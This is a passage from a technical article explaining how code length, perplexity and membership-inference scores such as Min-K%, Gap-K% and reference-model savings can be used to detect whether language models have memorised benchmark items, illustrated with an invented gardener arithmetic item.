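where L(θ) is the number of bits that describe the weights and Q_θ is the distribution they produce. Memorising a text lowers the second term and can raise the first.

L is hard to choose. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the same model can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another. Delétang's group counted 16 bits per parameter, which gives Llama 2 a length of 112 billion bits whether or not it has memorised the ferry item. Their adjusted rate therefore includes the size of the weights but cannot show what they store. The raw measure is better for a contamination test, because a memorised item's code is short only when the weights are left out.

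Prequential coding avoids describing the model's weights. The sender and the receiver start from the same untrained model. The sender encodes the first example with that model, both train on the example, and the sender encodes the second with the updated model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives the total code length as the sum of the examples' code lengths, each measured before the model trains on that example. By the end, the receiver also has the trained model. Delétang and colleagues point out that the only addition to the total is the length of the training program, which is far smaller than the weights.

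In practice the two sides retrain after blocks of examples, because retraining after each one would take too long. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) has them agree in advance on the form of the model, the learning algorithm and the random seeds, so that they make the same random choices during training and their models stay identical. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) used this kind of code to compress the labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 4.1 kilobits, about 2% of their uncompressed size.

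The ferry item shows how the methods differ. Suppose it costs 118 bits before memorisation and 70 afterwards, and that an ideal code for the weights would charge exactly the missing 48 bits for storing it. Suppose also that the model's general knowledge stays the same throughout. The bill for the item is then:

| Method | One copy in the data | Forty copies |
|---|---|---|
| Finished model, weights not counted | 70 bits | 2,800 bits |
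| Two-part code with an ideal code for the weights | 118 bits | 2,848 bits |
| Prequential code, item memorised after one copy | 118 bits | 2,848 bits |

With one copy of the item, memorisation saves no bits under either code when all the bits are counted. The two-part code uses 48 bits for the weights and 70 for the text, and the prequential code uses the full 118 because the model has not yet trained on the item. With forty copies, memorisation does save bits, since encoding every copy at 118 bits would take 4,720. A model that needs several copies to memorise the item would have a higher prequential total than the table gives, because more of the copies would take close to 118 bits.

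The prequential code can also be used to measure memorisation. If the item takes 118 bits to encode just before the model trains on it and 70 bits with the finished model, then 48 bits are saved, with the earlier version of the model as the reference model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) applies the same subtraction to a whole dataset. It estimates the description length of the final model as the area between the learning curve and the loss at which the curve levels off. In real training, part of an item's drop would come from general learning between the two measurements. The method also needs a copy of the model saved before it trained on the item, which developers may have but seldom publish.

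## Measuring the code length of a benchmark item

An investigator can measure an item's ideal code length by running the model once and summing the negative log probabilities of the item's tokens. The result depends on several choices, such as what text comes before the item and which part of the item is counted. Two measurements are comparable only if they use the same choices.

### The procedure

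The measurement has five steps:

1. Fix the exact string to score, including spaces, line breaks and labels such as "Answer:", and count its bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding of text on the web.
2. Split the string into tokens with the tested model's own tokeniser. Put the model's start token, a special marker for the beginning of a text, in front.
3. Run the model once over the whole sequence. This forward pass gives, at every position, a probability for each token that could come next.
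4. Look up the probability of the token that actually comes next at each position, and take minus its base-2 logarithm.
5. Add up these values to get the code length in bits. Divide by the number of bytes to get bits per byte.

The following invented item is exactly 250 bytes long:

> A gardener plants white tulips in 12 rows of 35. Frost kills 84 of the bulbs, and the gardener sells the surviving flowers in bunches of 8. How many full bunches can the gardener sell? A) 36 bunches B) 40 bunches C) 42 bunches D) 52 bunches Answer: C

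Suppose that after "white tulips in" the model assigns "12" a probability of 1/32, then "rows" 1/2 and "of" 0.8. Encoding these three tokens takes 5 bits, 1 bit and 0.32 bits. If all 60 tokens of the 250-byte item need 150 bits in total, the item takes 0.6 bits per byte. The uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, or 2,000 bits, so the raw compression rate is 150/2,000, or 7.5%.

The calculation is easy to get wrong. The model's output at each position is a prediction for the next token, so each token must be matched with the output from the position before it. Most software returns natural logarithms, which must be divided by 0.693 to give bits. Chat software often applies a "temperature" setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before picking a token, so the calculation must use the model's original probabilities.

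### Log-likelihood and perplexity

Many papers report the same measurement under other names. The log-likelihood of a text is the logarithm of its probability, usually the natural logarithm, so it equals minus 0.693 times the code length in bits. Log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of each token's probability, as Raschka (2026) describes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Perplexity is e raised to that average. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains perplexity as the geometric mean of the number of real choices the model has for each token.

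The table gives these quantities for the gardener item under two models that need the same number of bits but split the text differently.

| Quantity | Model with 60 tokens | Model with 75 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Code length | 150 bits | 150 bits |
| Log-likelihood | −104 | −104 |
| Bits per byte | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Log-perplexity | 1.73 | 1.39 |
| Perplexity | 5.7 | 4.0 |

The second model has a much lower perplexity only because it spreads the same 150 bits over more tokens. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2024) avoids this problem by dividing the code length by the number of characters. Characters and bytes give nearly the same result for English. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, however, so bits per byte can be used to compare models on the same text, but not to compare the difficulty of texts in different scripts.

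For a contamination test, the total number of bits saved matters more than the average saving per byte. A saving of 0.1 bits per byte amounts to 25 bits on the 250-byte gardener item but only 5 bits on a 50-byte item, which is much weaker evidence.

### Tokenisers and alternative tokenisations

Dividing by bytes removes the effect of the token count, but the tokeniser still influences the probabilities. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) cites an experiment by Lesci and colleagues on strings that a tokeniser could represent as either one token or two. Including the string in the vocabulary as a single token raised its probability by a factor of up to 17. A factor of 17 shortens the code by about 4 bits, so two equally good models with different tokenisers could differ by several bits on an item with an unusual name.

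A vocabulary also usually allows several ways to split the same string. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of "cab", which a small vocabulary can split as cab, ca/b, c/ab or c/a/b. The tokeniser produces one standard split, but the model gives some probability to the others, so the full probability of the string is the sum over all of them.

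Computing this sum exactly is impractical for all but short texts. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that the problem is #P-hard, which means nobody knows a fast general algorithm for it. Chirkova's group estimated the sum by sampling, using GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM. Counting the other splits shortened the code by about half a percent or less on most of their datasets, and by 2% at most. The reduction was larger for long, rare words and for text unlike the training data. On the gardener item, half a percent would be less than one bit and 2% would be three bits.

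Investigators can therefore normally use the standard split alone. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that the probabilities of all strings may then add up to less than 1. The Kraft inequality allows this, so the code remains valid but is slightly longer than necessary. The no-hypercompression inequality still holds, because its proof only requires the probabilities to add up to at most 1.

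### The start token, context and formatting

A model needs some input before it can make a prediction, but the first token of an item has no text before it. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking LLMs by compression*, solved this by putting an end-of-sentence token in front of each text. *Evaluation of Language Models in the Medical Context Under Resource-Constrained Settings* (2024) calculated perplexity from the first token of the text when it used a start token, and from the second when it didn't. If the first token of the gardener item takes 8 bits to encode, leaving it out reduces the total from 150 bits to about 142.

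*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) found that some developers of open models include the start token in pretraining and others do not. An investigator should follow the tested model's convention, because a start token that was absent from training gives the model an unfamiliar context.

Any other text before the item also changes its measured code length. A few solved examples in the same format would reduce the code length of the option labels and the word "Answer" to almost zero. Earlier items from the same benchmark would do the same, and might shorten the code further if the model had memorised the benchmark file in its published order. Scoring each item alone, after the start token, avoids these effects. However, a model may reproduce a memorised item only after the heading or web page text that came before it in training, and scoring the item alone would then miss the reduction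 in code length.

Formatting affects the code length because a memorised text is a particular sequence of tokens. If one copy of a mathematics problem contains typesetting commands and another has plain symbols, a model that memorised the first may compress the second much less well. Meister cites work by Chai and colleagues in which models were sensitive to typos and other changes in text format. The safest string to score is an exact copy of the one in the benchmark's public file.

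Invisible differences in the text can also change its tokens. An accented letter can be one Unicode character or a plain letter followed by an accent character, and the two forms have different byte counts. Many tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it. If an investigator ends the question with a space and tokenises the answer separately, the tokens may differ from those of the whole text. It is better to tokenise the complete string once and assign the tokens to its parts.

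### Which part to score

The code length of an item is the sum of the code lengths of its parts, provided that each part follows the earlier ones as context. The 150 bits of the gardener item might divide like this:

| Part | Bytes | Bits | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 184 | 128 | 0.70 |
| Options, given the question | 56 | 20 | 0.36 |
| Answer, given the question and options | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |

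Memorisation can shorten the code for the question more than for any other part of the item, because the question contains details that skill cannot predict, such as the 12 rows and the 84 dead bulbs. The wrong options are also useful, because a model that can do the arithmetic can predict that 42 will be among the options but cannot work out that the others are 36, 40 and 52.

The answer is the least informative part of a benchmark item. A model that guesses evenly among four letters needs 2 bits to encode the correct one, so memorising the letter can save at most 2 bits. A model that solves the problem saves the same 2 bits without memorising anything. Scoring only the answer makes sense when studying whether contamination raised a benchmark score, but it gives weak evidence about whether the item was in the training data.

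### What access the measurement needs

The procedure requires the probability the model assigns to every token in a text the investigator supplies. Downloadable weights are enough, because anyone who runs the model can read these probabilities from its output. A 60-token item needs only one short forward pass.

A commercial interface is enough only if it returns probabilities for text that the user supplies. OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 once did, and the software index Ecosyste.ms lists a tool from the research group EleutherAI that used it to calculate the perplexity of any file. Many interfaces return probabilities only for the tokens that the model generates. Providers also change what they return, so an investigator has to check the current documentation for the model being tested.

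If an interface lists the most probable candidates for the next generated token, an investigator can measure part of an item's code length by sending increasingly long portions of it. The first request contains the first token, the second contains the first two, and so on. Each reply gives the code length of the next token if that token is on the list. If it is not, its probability can be no higher than that of the last candidate listed, which gives only a minimum code length. The gardener item would need about 60 requests. On a chat service, the model would predict the start of a reply to an unfinished question rather than the rest of the question, so even a complete set of probabilities would not measure the item's code length.

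### What instruction training changes

A base model is the best choice for measuring code length, because pretraining teaches it to predict all kinds of text. Instruction training starts with more next-token prediction, this time on examples of requests and good responses. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that this stage updates all the model's weights and shifts its probabilities towards the patterns in those examples. Reinforcement learning usually follows, rewarding responses that people or automatic checks rate highly.

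Fine-tuning can lengthen the code for ordinary text. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback put nearly all the probability on a single next token, more so than base models. If a model gives 99% to one token and the text continues with another, the second token takes at least 6.6 bits to encode. Huang and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of their main comparison because such models predict responses to queries and are no longer general-purpose compressors.

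The wording and format of the input may also matter more after instruction training. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that answers from Llama 2's chat model varied more between paraphrases of a question than answers from its base model.

Memorised information can survive post-training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) inserted real documents into a stage of OLMo 2's training and compared the result with a twin model trained from the same random seed. After the official post-training recipe, 89% of the raw effect on the documents' scores remained. A chat model can therefore still show a saving in code length, but its controls and reference model have to allow for the general change that post-training makes to its probabilities. Comparing a chat model with a base reference model would mix the effects of memorisation and instruction training.

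Testing only the base model also has a drawback, because it can miss items that first entered the data during instruction training. The base model never trained on those items, so it would show no saving. When both versions are available, measuring both can help show at which stage an item entered.

### How much code length varies on new text

Tan and colleagues have made the broadest recent measurement of code lengths on text that models are unlikely to have memorised. For their benchmark, Uncheatable Eval, they periodically collect newly published text and score base models on it. Their September 2026 paper covers 80 models and 7,000 samples from July 2026, with 500 in each of 14 categories. Four categories are general text (English fiction, news, and English and non-English encyclopedia articles), five are scientific papers, and five are program code and its documentation.

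The group filtered out very short or corrupted samples, removed near-duplicates and converted the text to one standard Unicode form. They cut every sample to at most 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenisers, so that all the models scored the same text. For each category, they divided the total code length by the total raw size to get a compression rate. A model's overall score is the unweighted average of its 14 category rates.

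The table gives compression rates for five of the models, in percent of the raw size.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | English fiction | Non-English encyclopedia | Mathematics papers | C++ | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.3 | 9.17 | 6.09 | 5.98 | 3.16 | 6.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 9.89 | 7.45 | 6.36 | 3.94 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8.2 | 10.21 | 8.12 | 6.15 | 3.63 | 6.80 |
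| OLMo-3-7B | 7.3 | 10.41 | 11.08 | 6.77 | 4.71 | 7.54 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.1 | 13.38 | 18.72 | 10.53 | 6.93 | 11.15 |

Code length depends heavily on the type of text, even for a single model. At Gemma-4-31B's rates, 250 bytes of new fiction would take about 183 bits and 250 bytes of new C++ about 63. A code length of 150 bits would therefore be short for fiction but very long for C++, and a fixed cut-off in bits per byte could flag clean C++ and still miss memorised fiction.

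Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base have almost the same overall score but different strengths. For 250 bytes of text, Llama would need about 6 fewer bits than Qwen on fiction and about 6 more on C++. That difference is close to the 6.6-bit threshold for a known true distribution, even though neither model is likely to have seen the text. Across a hundred items, such savings would add up to hundreds of bits.

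Across the 80 models, those that did better on scientific papers than expected from their overall scores usually did so on program code as well (a correlation of 0.84). The same was true of news and fiction (0.81), but there was almost no such link between code and news. A reference model that matches the tested model on news articles may therefore be a poor match for it on a programming benchmark.

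Larger models also compress new text better. Tan's group fitted this curve to the rate over all categories, where P is the number of parameters in billions:

compression rate = 3.200 × P^−0.290 + 5.328

The curve accounts for 91.5% of the variation between models. It predicts 7.1% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 6.5% for one with 32 billion, a reduction of about 8% that has nothing to do with memorising the test text. Models with shorter codes on technical text also tended to score higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge (a rank correlation of −0.88). In an earlier study of 31 models, Huang and colleagues found an almost linear relation between compression and benchmark scores. A strong model therefore tends to have high scores and short codes even on a benchmark it has never seen.

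The training mixture can matter as much as size. OLMo-3-7B needs 49% more bits than Llama-3.1-8B for non-English encyclopedia articles but only 5% more for English fiction. Part of this gap may come from the tokenisers. In the non-English category, models whose tokens covered more bytes tended to compress better than their size would predict, but this relation was weak in the other 13 categories. More training can also lengthen the code for a particular kind of text. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, a model trained on the recommended amount of data from educational web pages needed 1.91 bits per byte for a set of Wikipedia articles. With five times as much training data, it needed 2.30, though it did better on most other tests.

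Length also affects the compression rate, because a model predicts text better when it has more of the document as context. Tan's group tracked the rates of 54 models over the first 32 kilobytes of scientific papers. Between the second kilobyte and kilobytes 16 to 32, the rate fell by 1.70 percentage points for Qwen3-8B-Base, 1.81 for Falcon-H1-7B, a hybrid model of similar size, and 1.27 for RWKV7-G1J-7.2B, a recurrent model that carries earlier text forward in a fixed-size memory. The group excluded the first kilobyte because it offers so little context. The entire gardener item would fit in that first kilobyte, so the category rates probably understate the rate for a clean item of its length.

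A model may have seen newly published text in training. Tan and colleagues note that developers' stated training cutoffs may be incomplete and that copies of a text may have circulated earlier. Later models can also train on the July samples, so the group has to keep collecting new ones.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for AI progress

The need for unseen text now matters in practice for AI policy. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Under the proposal, developers could agree on limits and commit not to pass each one until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The November post included OpenAI's own measurements.

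OpenAI measured 13 base models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

A change of tokeniser could distort this curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually covers the same text with fewer tokens, which raises the average number of bits per token even if the total stays the same. Measuring bits per byte would remove that problem. Mowshowitz also notes that the held-out set is small and that the curve hardly changes between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model is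 far more capable. Most of that progress came after pretraining.

Anthropic replied in December with its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code, so a limit on loss would not cover gains made at that stage.

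Any such measure also fails if the test text has leaked into training, because a model that has memorised the text will have a low perplexity on it regardless of its general ability. A private test set reduces this risk, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. If the set is published, they can, but the text can then enter later training data. Replacing the set regularly, as Uncheatable Eval does, avoids this problem. However, new text may be easier or harder to predict than the old, so developers would have to rescore their earlier models on each new set to keep the curve comparable.

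## Telling memorised text from easy text

The gardener item takes 150 bits under the tested model. The code could be that short because the model memorised the item, or because school arithmetic questions are easy to predict. Researchers have proposed several scores to tell these explanations apart, and they usually grade each one by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen non-member. An uninformative score has an AUC of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%.

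### Raw code length

The simplest score is the item's code length under the tested model T:

L_T(x) = Σ log2(1/p_T(token))

A shorter code is more suspicious. For texts with the same number of tokens, perplexity gives the same ranking.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 200,000 texts of 256 tokens with the largest version of GPT-2 and sorted them by perplexity. The texts with the lowest perplexity included a common software licence that the model had memorised in full. But many others just repeated a phrase such as "I love you", which is easy to predict after the first few repetitions. When the group checked a sample of the low-perplexity texts, they found that the model had memorised only 9% of those generated with the standard sampling method and 3% of those generated with a method that produced more varied text.

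### The ratio to zlib size

To correct for repetition, Carlini's group compared the model with zlib, an ordinary file compressor. It replaces repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies and gives common characters shorter codes. It has no training data, so it cannot have memorised anything. If Z(x) is the text's size in bits after zlib compression, the score is

L_T(x) / Z(x)

and a low ratio is suspicious. Suppose zlib shrinks the gardener item to 170 bytes, or 1,360 bits. The ratio is then 150/1,360, or 0.11. Fifty repetitions of "I love you" might take 40 bits under the model and 200 under zlib, a ratio of 0.2. The repeated phrase has a much shorter code than the gardener item but now looks less suspicious.

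The published version divides the log-perplexity, an average per token, by the total zlib size. This didn't matter when every text had 256 tokens. But benchmark items vary in length, so dividing an average by a total makes long items look memorised. Using totals for both avoids this.

The larger problem is that zlib finds repeated strings but not grammar, facts or arithmetic. If a model can calculate an answer, the model's code for it is short and zlib's is long, just as if the model had memorised it. The score is also erratic. *Adaptive Pre-training Data Detection for Large Language Models via Surprising Tokens* (2024) tested it with OLMo-7B on three sets of book text and reported AUCs of 74%, 48% and 53%.

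### Bits saved against a reference model

A second language model is a better guide to difficulty than zlib, because it also predicts grammar and facts. With a reference model R, the score is

bits saved = L_R(x) − L_T(x) = log2(p_T(x)/p_R(x))

If the gardener item takes 190 bits under the reference model and 150 under the tested model, the saving is 40 bits. Easy text has a short code under both models, so the saving is small. Carlini's group instead used the ratio of the two log-perplexities, which for this item is 150/190, or 0.79, if the models share a tokeniser. The no-hypercompression inequality does not limit the saving in bits, because the reference model is not the true distribution.

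The saving on an item is the sum of the savings on its tokens. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Both models give "is" a high probability, so the saving on that word is almost zero. If only the tested model has learned the number, most of the saving is on the digits. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top tenth of token positions accounted for 30% to 89% of the positive savings.

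Zhang, Shang and Li also checked whether savings indicate exposure to a text. For each token, they measured how much its probability under a 6.9-billion-parameter model rose when the training data included the text. Savings from a pair of smaller models predicted which tokens had gained most, with an AUC of 95%. A model's confidence alone did no better than chance, with an AUC of 48%. But they warn that a large saving on an isolated token can also come from legitimate learning.

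### The least expected tokens

Reference models are hard to find, since developers rarely disclose their training data and a new model is expensive to train. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score called Min-K% that needs only the tested model. It averages the log-probabilities of the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. Expressed in bits and with the sign reversed, this is

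Min-K%(x) = average of log2(1/p_T(token)) over the k% most expensive tokens

The idea is that unseen text usually contains a few very surprising words, while memorised text contains fewer. Shi's group tried several values of k on a validation set and chose 20%. The gardener item has 60 tokens, so the score covers the twelve that take the most bits to encode. If those twelve take 96 of the item's 150 bits, the score is 8 bits per token. A lower score would be more suspicious.

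The group tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia event pages. It has 394 pages from before 2017, treated as members of the training data, and 394 pages created after the start of 2023, treated as non-members. Min-K% had an average AUC of 72% across five models and both original and paraphrased text, compared with 67% for perplexity and 65% for the zlib ratio.

Min-K% makes no allowance for how predictable a position is. In the gardener item, almost any number could follow "white tulips in", so the number that does follow is bound to be surprising. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, therefore compare each token with the alternatives at the same position:

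z = (log p(token) − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all the tokens that could come next, weighted by their probabilities. The score is the average of the lowest k% of the z values, and a higher score is more suspicious. The mean μ is minus the entropy of the model's prediction. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) also uses a token's loss and this entropy.

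A newer score, Gap-K%, compares the token with the model's top prediction instead of the mean. Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Gap-K%*, define it as

g = (log p(token) − log p(top prediction)) / σ

They average g over a few neighbouring tokens, then take the mean of the lowest k% of these averages. They argue that a model more often confidently predicts the wrong token when the text is unseen.

The table gives z and g for the token "12" in the gardener item under two invented predictions. The token takes 5 bits in both cases.

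| Prediction after "white tulips in" | Entropy in bits | σ in bits | z for "12" | g for "12" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 numbers, including 12, at 1/32 each and 32 others at 1/64 each | 5.5 | 0.5 | +1.0 | 0 |
| "spring" at 31/32 and "12" at 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.86 | −5.6 | −5.7 |

In the first case, no other number is more likely than 12, so the 5 bits are no evidence against memorisation. In the second case, the model gave a different word a high probability, which suggests that it had not memorised the sentence. Over the whole item, the twelve lowest z values might average −0.8 and the twelve lowest smoothed g values −1.4. Both averages are hard to interpret without the scores of comparable clean items.

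Kwak and Kim tested all these scores on Pythia-12B, an open model with public training data. They used 64-token WikiMIA passages and MIMIR, a benchmark whose members and non-members come from nearly identical distributions.

| Score | WikiMIA | MIMIR, Wikipedia | MIMIR, general web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 61.9% | 53.5% | 51.1% |
| zlib ratio | 63.5% | 54.3% | 51.1% |
| Min-K% | 66.5% | 54.2% | 51.5% |
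| Min-K%++ | 72.6% | 57.9% | 51.7% |
| Gap-K% | 74.8% | 58.6% | 52.0% |

The ranking is almost the same in every column, but the AUCs are much lower on MIMIR. Even the best score is barely above chance on its general web text, although AUCs on GitHub code range from 71% to 74%. Much of the success on WikiMIA may therefore come from differences between older and newer articles rather than from memorisation.

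A single token is weak evidence of whether a text was in the training data. On WikiMIA, the probability of the actual token was more than three standard deviations below that of the top prediction for 39.9% of tokens in non-member texts and 35.5% in member texts. Replacing the mean with the top prediction did not improve Min-K%++ until Kwak and Kim also averaged over neighbouring tokens, and the gain almost disappeared when they shuffled the tokens first. This would make sense if models memorise continuous stretches of text.

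The AUC of the refined scores also drops more than that of raw loss when the tested model has had instruction training. On a newer version of WikiMIA, the AUC of Min-K%++ was 82.7% for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 73.1% for the instruction-trained version. The AUC of raw loss fell only from 66.9% to 64.9%.

### Tokens the model gets wrong

Two methods from January 2026 combine a reference model with a focus on difficult tokens. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at positions where the tested model's top prediction is wrong. Their reasoning is that both models usually give a high probability to the easy tokens, which therefore reveal little. At a difficult position, training on the text can raise the right token's probability without making it the top prediction. Their Error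 Zone score is

EZ(x) = P / N

where P is the sum of the savings at those positions and N is the sum of the losses, meaning the extra bits on tokens that the tested model predicts less well than the reference. Suppose the tested model's top prediction is wrong for 20 of the gardener item's 60 tokens, and that it saves 36 bits on some of these and loses 6 on the others. The score is then 6. The other 40 tokens supply the remaining 10 bits of the 40-bit saving.

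The group fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for three passes over the data and used the original GPT-2 as the reference. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method detected 66.3% of the texts used for fine-tuning, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method.

The ratio ignores the size of the saving. If P were 0.6 bits and N were 0.1, the score would still be 6, although a difference of half a bit is no evidence of memorisation. The score is also undefined for a perfectly memorised item. If the top prediction is right at every position, P and N are both zero, even though the saving could be close to the full 190 bits.

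In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026) take the tokens with the lowest probabilities under the tested model and score the text by the fraction that have a higher probability under that model than under the reference. If nine of the gardener item's twelve least probable tokens do, the score is 0.75. This score had no consistent advantage over the plain likelihood ratio, which adds up the bits saved. With a small Llama model, its AUC was 73% on one set of clinical notes, against 67% for the ratio. On another set the two were almost equal, and on film reviews the ratio did better.

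Both groups tested fine-tuned models, which are often trained on a small dataset several times, and had the ideal reference, the same model before fine-tuning. Detection is much harder when training leaves a weaker trace. Ilić's group also fine-tuned GPT-2 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. On one set of news articles, the share of members detected at a 1% false-positive rate was 82.6% after full fine-tuning and 1.5% after LoRA. An item that appeared once in pretraining may also leave only a weak trace, and an earlier version of the model is rarely available as a reference.

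### Unintended memorisation

Morris and colleagues turned the comparison with a reference model into a definition of memorisation. They start with entropies. Let X be the training data, Θ the general pattern that produces such data, and Θ̂ the trained model. The information about the data in the trained model is H(X) − H(X | Θ̂), the reduction in uncertainty about X that comes from having the model. Part of this is general knowledge. What remains is unintended memorisation:

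mem_U(X, Θ̂, Θ) = H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂)

The first term measures how uncertain someone is about the data when they know the general pattern, and the second measures how uncertain they remain when they also have the trained model. Morris's group call the rest of the model's information about the data intended memorisation, or generalisation.

Entropy is an average over a distribution, but an investigator has one model and one text. The group therefore switch to Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. K(x | θ) is the length of the shortest such program when it can use θ as an additional input. For a reference model θ and a tested model θ̂, the definition becomes

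mem_U(x, θ, θ̂) = K(x | θ) − K(x | θ, θ̂)

This is how many bits shorter the shortest description of the text becomes when someone who already has the reference model also gets the tested model. It depends only on the text and the two finished models, so an outsider doesn't need to know how the developer trained them. Morris's group prove that, on average, this version is within a constant of the entropy version.

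No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the group use code lengths as estimates. The code length under the reference model, L_R, stands in for the first term. For the second term, an encoder with both models can use whichever gives the shorter code, so the estimate is the smaller of L_R and L_T:

unintended memorisation ≈ L_R − min(L_R, L_T) = max(0, L_R − L_T)

The result is the number of bits saved, or 0 if the tested model saves none. For the gardener item it is 190 − 150, or 40 bits. If the item took 200 bits under the tested model, the encoder would use the reference model and the result would be 0. The estimate leaves out the one extra bit a real decoder would need to select the model.

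Replacing negative savings with zero biases the average over many items upward. Suppose the tested model saves 10 bits on one clean item and loses 10 on another. The average saving is zero, but replacing the loss with zero raises the average estimate of unintended memorisation to 5 bits. A test that pools items should therefore keep the negative values.

Morris's example of 2^100 shows how the estimate can differ from the definition. A random 31-digit number takes about 103 bits to encode, but a very short program can calculate 2^100, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low and there is almost nothing to memorise. The estimate agrees with the definition only if the reference model can also do the calculation. If the reference model gives every digit a probability of one tenth and the tested model calculates the answer correctly, the estimate is about 103 bits of memorisation where there may be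 none.

The estimate of memorisation therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference model. For random sequences, Morris's group knew the true distribution and used it as the reference. For web text, they tried two reference models. One had the same number of parameters as the tested model but was trained on the whole dataset instead of part of it. The other, which they call an oracle, was the model that compressed the evaluation text best, and it could have many more parameters. As the training set grew, memorisation measured against the oracle rose and then fell, because the small models began to learn general patterns, which the oracle predicted better.

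The equal-sized reference model had also trained on the tested model's texts. This was acceptable because the group had removed duplicates and each text was a tiny part of a much larger dataset, so the reference probably retained little about any one of them. An outsider can't assume a reference model has retained little about a popular benchmark, which may have dozens of copies on the web.

### Choosing a reference model

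Some of the gardener item's 40 bits could reflect a better model rather than memorisation. At the rates that Tan, Li and Shen measured on new mathematics papers, Gemma-4-31B would need about 16 fewer bits than OLMo-3-7B to encode 250 bytes of text.

Controls, which are similar items that neither model has seen, give an estimate of the saving to expect without memorisation. Suppose they average 200 bits under the reference model and 176 under the tested model, a 12% saving. With the same saving, the gardener item should take about 167 bits under the tested model. It takes 150, so the other 17 bits of saving could be due to memorisation. Savings vary between individual controls, so a calibrated threshold has to allow for that variation.

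Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) show in *MemGuard-Alpha* that comparing models without such a correction can be badly misleading. They gave seven models prompts about the share prices of large American companies and tried to identify which models had trained on data from a given date. Raw scores, including loss and Min-K%, gave AUCs of up to 99%. When they rescaled each model's scores relative to its own usual range, the AUCs fell to between 48.7% and 53.7%, because the raw scores had mostly reflected differences between the models.

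If the reference model has also memorised the item, the saving shrinks and the memorisation is harder to detect. If the gardener item took 155 bits under such a reference instead of 190, the saving would fall from 40 bits to 5. To avoid this, Carlini's group suggested either training the reference on separate data or using a much smaller model trained on the same data, since small models memorise less. The second option is convenient because developers often release several sizes of a model, but it doesn't always work. Shi's group used smaller models from the same families on WikiMIA and got an average AUC of 66%, slightly below the 67% for perplexity alone.

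On the three sets of book text, *Adaptive Pre-training Data Detection* used OLMo-1B as the reference for OLMo-7B. The AUCs were 34%, 43% and 45%, while OLMo-7B's perplexity alone gave between 58% and 62%. Shared training data could explain a fall to 50%, but an AUC below 50% means that the larger model tended to save more on the non-members, so members and non-members probably also differed in some other way.

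*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) used reference models that had not trained on general web data. Two had trained on synthetic text from GPT models and a third on freely licensed text. Such models are less likely to have seen a benchmark, but their unusual training data can make them worse at predicting the benchmark's style, which inflates the savings. A model that finished training before the benchmark was published cannot have seen newly written items, but it is usually weaker than the tested model, so the correction from controls has to be larger.

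Differences between tokenisers affect scores computed token by token. Suppose "bunches" is one token under the tested model and takes 6 bits, while the reference splits it into "bun" and "ches", which take 5 bits and 2. The tested model saves 1 bit on the word, but comparing the first token of each would show a loss of 1 bit, and every later comparison would be misaligned. An investigator can instead add up the bits between points where both models have a token boundary and compare those sums. The total saving on an item needs no alignment, although the choice of tokeniser can still shift it by a few bits. Jawad's group avoided the problem by using pairs of models with a shared tokeniser.

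### The adversarial compression ratio

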